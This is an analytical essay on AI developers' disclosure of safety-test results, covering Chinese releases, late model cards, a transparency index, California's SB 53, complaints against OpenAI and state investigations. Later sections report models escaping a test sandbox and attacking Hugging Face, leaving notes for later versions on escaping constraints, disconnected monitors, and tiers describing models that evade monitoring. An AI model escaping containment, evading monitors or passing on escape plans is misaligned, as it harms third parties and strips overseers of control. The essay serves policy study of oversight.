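Until recently, almost no law required AI developers to publish safety results, so what they have published shows what they disclose by choice. The newest system cards are less purely voluntary, because a system card can now also count towards compliance with California law. In the simple model, developers who can choose publish nearly everything, as long as testing costs little and the audience assumes that unpublished results are bad, but real developers have published much less.

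### Nine Chinese developers

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine, or 1.1%, had one at or before launch. For 813 releases it found no safety disclosure at all. (Press accounts do not explain the other 13.)

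SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and reported something specific, such as the rate of harmful output or successful jailbreaks. A general claim to have trained the model safely did not count. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that 116 of the 857 were research models, and that a result for a main model did not count for its other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a result for one of them therefore scores one out of eight. Companies also differ in how they name and count versions, and SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank companies.

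The strict counting may exaggerate how little developers publish about the models that matter most, but it does not fully account for the lack of published results. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering computer intrusion, biology and loss of control.

SemiAnalysis found that about 95% of releases came with no test result, but it acknowledges that the companies may have run tests in private. That share alone can't show how many results they withheld, as the earlier example illustrates if each release is treated as coming from a separate developer. If developers had tested only one release in ten, about 95% of releases would have no published result, and about one in 20 of those would conceal a bad score. The share would also be 95% if developers had tested every release and publishing a result hurt them as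 much as losing 47 points, because only scores above about 95 would then be worth publishing. In that case, every release without a published result would have a hidden one.

Developers certainly do some private testing. DeepSeek states in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models, though the statement alone doesn't prove that it does. Developers also file public-facing models on a government registry, which ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* examines, so officials may have seen results that the public has not. But those results may include little about dangerous abilities, since SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users.

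CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, provides better evidence. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests that the institute published in July 2025 on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai). The institute rated nine of the models as medium risk and only four as lower risk. When a developer publishes nothing, readers usually can't be sure that its models were tested, and this doubt protects it. Here readers know that the tests took place, but they can't match most of the reported results to a model because CAICT anonymised them.

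### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Western developers have published more, but sometimes late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental, said it had already tested the model for safety, and promised a card once the model was generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, but critics complained that it contained little about dangerous abilities.

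Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to be open about their safety work, including whether outsiders such as governments took part in testing. In an open letter at the end of August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking this promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But a developer can give an institute access after release, so this reply alone did not show that anyone outside Google had examined the model before the public began using it.

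During the three weeks without a card, outsiders had good reason to believe that Google had tested the model, because it employed people to do so and had published results for earlier models. In the terms of the example, q was close to 1, and a strict reader should have taken silence as bad news. But the developer may have had a good result and not yet written it up, which is another innocent explanation for silence that the example leaves out. Outsiders could not rule this out until the card appeared, and any warning in it would then have been three weeks late.

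The card also did not report what the model could do without its safeguards. *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, advised Google DeepMind to publish results for models with their safeguards removed.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card. Researchers at rival companies criticised this publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results. It published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after launch. The card reported that Grok 4 had outscored human experts on biology tests, including one on practical laboratory work with viruses, and that xAI filtered requests of this kind.

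Before Hendrycks spoke, an outsider could place xAI in any of the three groups. xAI had published much less about its testing than Google, so it was easier to believe that it had run no test. Anyone who trusted Hendrycks could rule that out, but still could not tell whether Grok 4 had passed. When the card came out, it showed roughly the result that the virus test is meant to detect, in a model that people had been using for six weeks. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how well the filters worked, which outsiders also could not judge during those six weeks.

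### Thirteen companies compared

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows how common such gaps are. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company disclosed enough. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

Much of this fall may come from tougher criteria. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions. Of the others, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the rest stricter. For instance, a company used to earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The set of companies assessed also changed.

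According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, gave figures for its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

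In the Index, 12 of the 13 companies earned a point for evaluating their model's capabilities before release and publishing the results at release. A second indicator, with nearly identical wording, covers risks instead of capabilities, and only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned that point. Google, scored on Gemini 2.5, and xAI, scored on Grok 4's predecessor, did not.

These companies know how to run a test and publish a number on launch day, so paperwork is unlikely to explain the gap. Wan and colleagues' explanation is that a capability score helps to sell the model, whereas a risk score could expose the company to lawsuits. The economic models treat the legal risk as a cost of disclosure, and such a cost stops unravelling even if everyone knows that the developer has tested.

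A company receives no point on this indicator if it never evaluated the risks, evaluated them but published nothing, or published late, as Google did. Nine companies received no point, and the score alone does not show which of these reasons applies to each.

### How buyers treat missing information

Unravelling also needs an audience that reacts sensibly to missing information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, using a simulated market with 330 participants. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and a correct answer earned 30 coins, worth a few pence. Good systems were right 90% of the time, while bad ones, called lemons after the slang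 for a defective used car, were right only 15% of the time. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

Each system had one rating for accuracy and another for the quality of its training data. Good systems rated highly on both. Every lemon had poor data, but a third of the lemons still had a high accuracy rating, like a model that does well on a benchmark and badly in practice. Some participants saw no ratings, and others saw only accuracy, which the researchers called partial disclosure. The market contained three, six or nine lemons out of ten, and participants did not know how many.

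The design fixes how well a participant could do by delegating decisions. The last column gives the measured change in earnings per task, out of a possible 300 coins, from showing the accuracy rating.

| Lemons out of ten | Correct answers from a system picked at random | Correct answers from a system with a high accuracy rating | Extra coins earned with the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
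| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

With six lemons, the rating makes delegating better than deciding alone, when it would otherwise be worse. With nine, the rating does not make delegating the better choice, because three of the four highly rated systems are lemons. Participants who saw the rating did not delegate more often than those who saw nothing, but they chose better systems when they delegated.

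Another 30 participants saw both ratings in the market with nine lemons, so they could pick out the one good system every time. They earned 91 coins more per task than participants who saw no ratings. Yet they handed over only 58% of their decisions, although the good system would almost certainly have beaten their own judgment. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this.

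Participants did not adjust well for information they could not see. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their guesses did not improve significantly, even though they learned after every decision whether it had been right. With nine lemons in the market, participants who saw no ratings or only accuracy ratings still delegated about a third of their decisions to an AI system, while a buyer as sceptical as Milgrom's would have delegated almost none.

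The researchers chose which ratings to show, so a blank rating did not mean that the seller was hiding something. The experiment therefore tests whether buyers allow for missing information, but not whether they infer that a seller who withholds a rating has something to hide. Jin and colleagues tested the latter, and their players did not fully make that inference either. Buyers of frontier models have even less reason to be careful about some dangers. Participants in the experiment lost money when they chose a bad product, but a company that buys a model able to help with biological weapons may never be harmed by that ability.

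### The case for leaving it to developers

One argument for voluntary disclosure is that developers have reputations to protect, since they release models every few months and need the trust of the same customers, journalists and officials each time. The Transparency Index offers some support for this argument. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and scores rose by almost 10 points. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their models from theft, partly in response to the Index. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which have the staff to read such documents and could be liable themselves if a model malfunctions.

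Rankings may also encourage companies to improve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose two places in the ranking.

Voluntary reporting can also change quickly. A developer that invents a better test can publish the results the same week, without waiting for an official form. Wan and colleagues used the same indicators in 2023 and 2024, then replaced or revised most of them for 2025, partly because the models had changed so much. For example, they added questions about AI agents. If a law had required companies to use the 2023 indicators, they would have had to keep answering questions that experts had abandoned.

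The third argument, from the economic models, is that a developer allowed to keep a bad result private has more reason to look for one, and can then fix any problem it finds.

Developers can also promise in advance to report bad news. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the second level of its safety scale. Google DeepMind's framework was more tentative, saying that the company "aims to share information" with authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious risk that safeguards had not reduced.

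The value of these promises depends on whether developers keep them when they become inconvenient. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that reviewers for the July 2026 index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+. Developers have the most reason to rewrite a promise when they expect a test result that would trigger it, and readers who see only the new wording cannot tell whether such a result prompted the change.

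Reputation also matters more to some developers than to others. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five landed in the middle of the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Other companies do not seem to mind a low rank, and they may well be the ones a regulator most needs to hear from. xAI tied for last place with 14 points. When Reuters asked it in December 2025 about its grade in another ranking, it answered "Legacy media lies", apparently automatically, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The following July it fell three places in that ranking, and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists it among four companies that did not answer the organisers' survey.

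Developers have mostly used their freedom over timing to publish later. Of the 31 Chinese results, 22 appeared after launch, and the cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 followed their models' launches by three and six weeks. Developers can also choose their own tests and how to report the results, which makes selective reporting easier. A regulator could keep much of the benefit of flexibility by setting a legal deadline and giving developers more freedom over methods, but it would then have to watch for tests chosen to make models look safer.

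This evidence weakens the argument about testing less than it weakens the other two. None of the surveys shows that companies would have tested as much under a duty to disclose, and xAI reported in Grok 4's card that it had found a dangerous ability and filtered the requests that would exploit it. But in the economic models, much of the pressure to test comes from an audience that is suspicious of developers who publish nothing, and there is little sign of such suspicion. Google and xAI were both able to launch a leading model without a card, and hundreds of Chinese releases have never had a published result. Without that suspicion, a developer has only its own reasons to test, such as avoiding lawsuits or concern about harm. Those reasons may be strong at some companies, but outsiders cannot count the private tests that result.

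## California's SB 53 and the complaints against OpenAI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise the results of the assessments they carry out under it, but it does not prohibit any model.

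### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers have to publish anything about safety tests. Smaller ones must post basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

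The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore excludes a model that helps a human hacker, unless the model does the hacking largely on its own. An earlier draft, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), also covered models that assist in a cyberattack.

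### Where the law requires a test

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it approaches ten matters, including how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with what it has written. The law does not name any test that the developer must run. If a developer commits in its framework to putting the virus questions to every new model, it has a legal duty to run that test. The duty is much weaker if the developer commits to doing so "where appropriate", and there may be no duty at all if the framework doesn't mention viruses.

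By the time it releases a model, a large developer must also publish summaries of the assessments it conducted under its framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. If the framework promises a test, SB 53 therefore requires the developer both to run it and to disclose the result, so a missing result is a violation whatever the reason.

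Neither duty applies to tests that the framework does not call for. A developer could run ten extra tests in private and publish only the two that went well. The ban on misleading statements might prohibit this if the published results gave a false picture of the risk, but someone would first have to learn about the other eight tests.

The law treats risks from a developer's own use of its models differently. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use. This includes assessments that the developer's framework does not mention, but the developer has no duty to make an assessment unless the framework promises one. In the economic example, requiring developers to disclose tests without requiring them to test led them not to test. The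 rule should do less harm here, because the summaries are confidential and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop a model from being used, so a developer loses little by reporting a bad result. The earlier draft would have made developers publish these assessments.

| Kind of test | Does the developer have to run it? | Who sees the result? | What can a missing result mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's test that its framework promises | Yes | The public, in summary | Hidden or never run, and a violation either way |
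| A large developer's other tests before release | No | Nobody, unless the developer chooses | Passed, failed or untested |
| A large developer's tests of risk from internal use | Only if its framework promises them | The Office of Emergency Services, in summary | Never run, or illegally withheld |
| A smaller frontier developer's tests | No | Nobody, unless the developer chooses | Passed, failed or untested |

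The committee's amendments of July 2025 would have required developers to disclose more. Developers would have had to state whether a model had reached one of their own danger thresholds, explain why the evidence supported their conclusion, and tell the Attorney General within 15 days the first time a model reached such a threshold. The final law includes none of these requirements. Developers still have to report "critical safety incidents", but a bad test result does not normally count as one. For instance, a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

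Developers also help decide when an updated model needs a new report. The law requires one for a "substantially modified" version, and the developer's framework describes how it decides whether a version qualifies. Brittney Gallagher, a vice-president of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, gives a possible example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. According to Gallagher, Google released an update to its Deep Think system in February 2026 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for the Gemini 3 Pro model. Google first said that its existing safety evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that it had carried out more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that the update had been running on the new model. During that week the public could not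 tell whether Google had tested the update or what it had found.

### Redactions, false statements and fines

A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A marked redaction in a results section is more informative than an omission because it at least suggests that the developer has a result. But the five-year rule covers only what a developer removed from a published document, and SB 53 does not require it to keep records of tests it never published or a list of all the tests it ran. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the results of their risk assessments and allowed the Attorney General to request unredacted records.

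SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. This lets the state punish some false statements that would otherwise have no penalty. A developer whose model failed the virus test now risks a penalty if it writes, "We did not run that test." The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that has not tested its model may honestly believe the model is safe, which would meet the good-faith condition, but the act does not settle whether it is reasonable to call a model safe after choosing not to test it.

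The employees who run the tests know best what a developer has left out. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, includes protections for staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously inside the company. These protections do more to expose failed tests than tests that nobody ran. If the company skipped a test it had promised, an employee who knows this can report a violation. But if the company never promised the test, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger, which is hard to show without the missing result.

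Under the act, only large developers face civil penalties, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If the state discovers a hidden result one time in five, the expected fine is at most $200,000. If the model would earn $100 million a month and publishing the result would delay its release by a day, hiding the result would save the company more than $3 million. The fine could still matter if the state counted many violations or the company feared the publicity. Gallagher doubts that the fine deters much, noting that investors value OpenAI at $730 billion.

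### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) disclosed that the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, so the complaint was not about a missing test result. The tests measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws, do so consistently, and carry out a whole attack in a simulated network. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" level of cyber capability. Because it could not rule this out, it treated the model as High, which it had never done before for cybersecurity.

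The complaint relied on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out what the company must do at that level. For example, before using a model on a large scale internally, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, which means the model acting against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI did not have these safeguards in place before release.

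OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had gone through its full testing and governance process and had not shown this autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

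The framework's wording favours the Midas Project's reading. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in a column describing the danger. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition. A court could still read the two columns together, as OpenAI does. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous.

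OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it treated the model as if it did. It also could not measure autonomy definitively, but it relied on the proxy tests and treated the model as if it lacked autonomy. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, a developer without a good test for autonomy can avoid the extra safeguards, just like a developer with a good test and a reassuring result.

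The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The missing risk levels for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI designated a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its safety framework under SB 53. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines three risk tiers for each area except manipulation. For loss of control, a tier 1 model performs below human experts and deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up. A tier 2 model roughly matches an expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. A tier 3 model surpasses the best experts, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control.

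*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's second set of complaints, published in September. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of their system cards gave a tier for any category. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules.

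OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying with SB 53. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in evaluating emerging risks and developing safeguards, and shares its findings through its system cards and safety frameworks. OpenAI added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer framework explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not explain in its replies why it published no tiers.

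A reader can work out some of the missing tiers from the older framework. Its April 2025 version defines Critical cyber capability in almost the same words as the newer framework defines tier 3, so a reader who knows that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity can infer that it belongs in tier 3. For biological and chemical weapons, the definition of High matches tier 2 and that of Critical matches tier 3.

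The complaint is strongest on loss of control, because the older framework has no such category. The framework sets levels for AI self-improvement, which is only part of the problem, and lists related abilities, such as autonomy and undermining safeguards, as research topics without levels. OpenAI did run relevant tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about fifty pages to alignment and to how well monitors can detect misbehaviour, including evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. But the public did not get OpenAI's overall rating.

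Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) reports the Midas Project's view that the rating matters because, without it, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra's safeguards are the ones OpenAI's framework requires for a model at that tier. That is true, but even with a published tier, outsiders would have little to check the safeguards against, because the framework does not list the safeguards for each tier. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not release a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable.

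### What a regulator can conclude from a missing tier

A missing tier for loss of control could mean that OpenAI never assigned one, or that it assigned one, whether low or high, and did not publish it. OpenAI may also have recorded the tier elsewhere, since the framework says that OpenAI documents its results in a separate model report. Or the model may have used too little computing power for the framework to apply, although OpenAI did not offer this as a defence.

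OpenAI has a better legal defence if it never assigned the model a tier than if it assigned one and did not disclose it. An assigned tier is a result of an assessment under OpenAI's framework, and SB 53 requires a summary of such results by the day of release. OpenAI could argue that its fifty pages of test results are a sufficient summary, but they would omit its own conclusion. If OpenAI never assigned a tier, the question is whether it broke its framework, which commits it to assigning tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

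An unconditional promise in the framework to assign every model a tier for loss of control and publish it would have closed this gap, because publishing a card without a tier would then break the law whatever the reason. The July 2025 amendments would also have helped by requiring developers to report whether a model had reached a threshold.

Willingness to publish a Critical cyber rating gives the regulator only weak evidence that a company has little to hide, because the rating also advertises how capable the model is. A high rating for loss of control would have no such benefit. Wan and colleagues suggested the same difference between capability scores and risk scores. The regulator also had outside reasons for concern. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident led to state investigations.

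A missing tier therefore justifies asking OpenAI for it, but not assuming that Astra is dangerous. SB 53 gives officials no power to demand test records, so the Attorney General would have to use general powers of investigation or go to court. Asking could still work, because OpenAI is not allowed to give a materially misleading answer about catastrophic risk. As Bar-Gill and Porat pointed out, a direct question combined with a penalty for lying comes close to a duty to disclose.

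### Why binding promises become vaguer

Requiring developers to follow their own commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. The strict requirement at issue in February is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the company now designates a newer, more flexible document as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI described the newer document as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. If the law requires OpenAI to follow only the newer document, the state may no longer be able to enforce the older requirement.

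Gallagher describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result, but his remark suggests that a strict promise can bias how a company interprets a test, as well as discourage it from running one.

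Precise promises are much easier to check than vague ones, such as a promise of "appropriate" honesty. In August 2025, before the law applied, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. Anyone could compare that rate with the limit, and xAI had to argue that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

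The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that prescribing so little is a strength of SB 53, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers should not write technical standards, but proposes that an independent expert body write them under government supervision, as one does for accounting rules in the United States. Such a body could require every developer to run a test for loss of control and publish the result, and could replace the test when a better one appeared.

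### Audits in California, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Supporters of SB 53 summarised the group's approach as "trust but verify". In its report, the group argued that developers can disclose only what they know, and that outside assessors are more numerous, more varied and freer of commercial ties. It also recorded concerns that there were few qualified assessors and no agreed standards for their work.

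The Assembly committee added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but the final law does not include it. From 2030, an independent auditor would have reported every year on whether each large developer had substantially complied with its framework. The developer would have had to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a short summary. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and chose 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

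The auditor would also have had to report any part of the framework too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. Both complaints against OpenAI involve such wording. An auditor might have flagged the disputed sentence about autonomy, or asked when it is "appropriate and practicable" to assign a tier. But the first audit would have come four years too late for GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher also points out that an auditor can easily approve a company that promised very little.

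Illinois's legislature has gone further than California's by passing SB 315, which would require frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), this is the first such requirement in the United States, and Governor JB Pritzker has announced plans to sign the bill. If the auditor sees a developer's internal records, the audit could show whether the developer failed a test promised in its framework or never ran it. The audit might not uncover a bad result from a test that the developer ran on its own initiative.

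New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is closer to California's law. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It takes effect at the start of 2027. The Assembly committee compared the two bills in July 2025, before New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act. At that stage, New York's bill required developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's fines ran to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The shorter deadline would reveal accidents sooner but would not reveal failed tests. New York's bill required less disclosure about tests, because it had no equivalent of the report that California requires with each new model. The committee also listed an independent audit among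 New York's requirements, but Faegre Drinker describes both states' laws as relying on self-reporting, which implies that the audit was dropped from the final law.

OpenAI itself called for a stronger law in August 2026, arguing that California's rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). On 9 September it endorsed four state bills awaiting Newsom's decision, according to *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026). One would require independent assessments of AI risks, and another would set standards for AI auditors. Nair interprets the endorsement as an attempt to shape national rules in favour of established companies, although OpenAI was also lobbying for those rules to exempt start-ups, which would spare them the cost of compliance. The endorsement reveals little about OpenAI's own test results, because a developer risks little by supporting an audit bill and will not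 face an audit unless the bill becomes law.

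## State investigations of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

State attorneys general can demand a developer's test records without SB 53, by using older laws against deceptive business practices. Alabama and California both did so in 2026, after a test at OpenAI harmed another company.

In July, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, the models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI explained in its technical report that it had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' true capabilities. Although the test itself was dangerous, STREAM's warning about tests run only with safeguards on suggests that disabling them was the more informative way to test.

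### The letter from fifteen states

On 3 August 2026 the attorneys general of Iowa, Alabama, Texas and 12 other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking the company to preserve 11 kinds of record (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They did not yet ask OpenAI to hand over the records, but warned that courts could penalise it for losing them. Apart from general material on the attack, most of the list concerned testing, safeguards and internal warnings.

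| Records the letter asked OpenAI to keep | What they could show |
|---|---|
| How OpenAI discovered the intrusion | When staff first knew |
| Internal reviews of the intrusion, and public statements about it | Whether OpenAI told the public what it had found |
| Past and current tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, including a test called ExploitGym | Which hacking tests OpenAI ran, and the results |
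| Earlier break-ins by its models | Whether the July attack had precedents |
| Notes that a model left for later versions of itself, some on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and OpenAI's response | Whether OpenAI acted on a warning |
| Policies and oversight meant to keep tests safe | Which safeguards the July test should have had |
| Concerns, complaints and recommendations about further safeguards for tests, such as more human monitoring | Who gave a warning, and when |
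| Material on staff who were involved in any of this or knew about it | Whom to question |

The states knew to ask about some of these things only because people had talked to journalists. For example, Reuters had written about the notes and reported that OpenAI had found monitoring systems disconnected in earlier tests.

The letter also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. The request was understandable after the attack, but another developer might conclude that demanding tests invite trouble with the authorities and choose easier ones that reveal less. Florida's attorney general went further and sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking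 attacks*.

### Alabama's subpoena

The Alabama Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI for records on 20 August. *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) made 16 requests and set a deadline of 14 September. It sought all documents about the test that led to the attack, a detailed description of the safety measures in place, and documents on any other break-in by an OpenAI model. It also required OpenAI to name every employee, officer and agent who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test.

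The instructions matter as much as the requests, because they limit how OpenAI can stay silent:

- If OpenAI has nothing that matches a request, it must say so in its response.
- If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why.
- If OpenAI withholds a document on grounds of legal privilege, it must still give the date, author, recipients and general subject.
- OpenAI must hand over earlier versions of each document, along with data showing when someone created and last changed the file.
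- The person responsible for the response must swear that the search was complete and that OpenAI has concealed nothing.

A sworn statement that no records exist is much better evidence that a developer ran no test than a system card that leaves the test out, although it is not proof. The person who signs the statement risks prosecution if it is false, and a colleague or a computer log could show that it is. The demand for earlier versions also helps expose selective reporting, since a draft may contain a result that the published report omits.

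Even so, the subpoena does not cover every test. It asks for everything about the unreleased model involved in the attack, which would include any virus test OpenAI ran on it. For OpenAI's other models, the requests mainly cover hacking tests, break-ins and the safety of the testing process. OpenAI could answer all 16 requests truthfully without mentioning that one of these other models had failed a virus test, unless someone had complained about how OpenAI ran the test.

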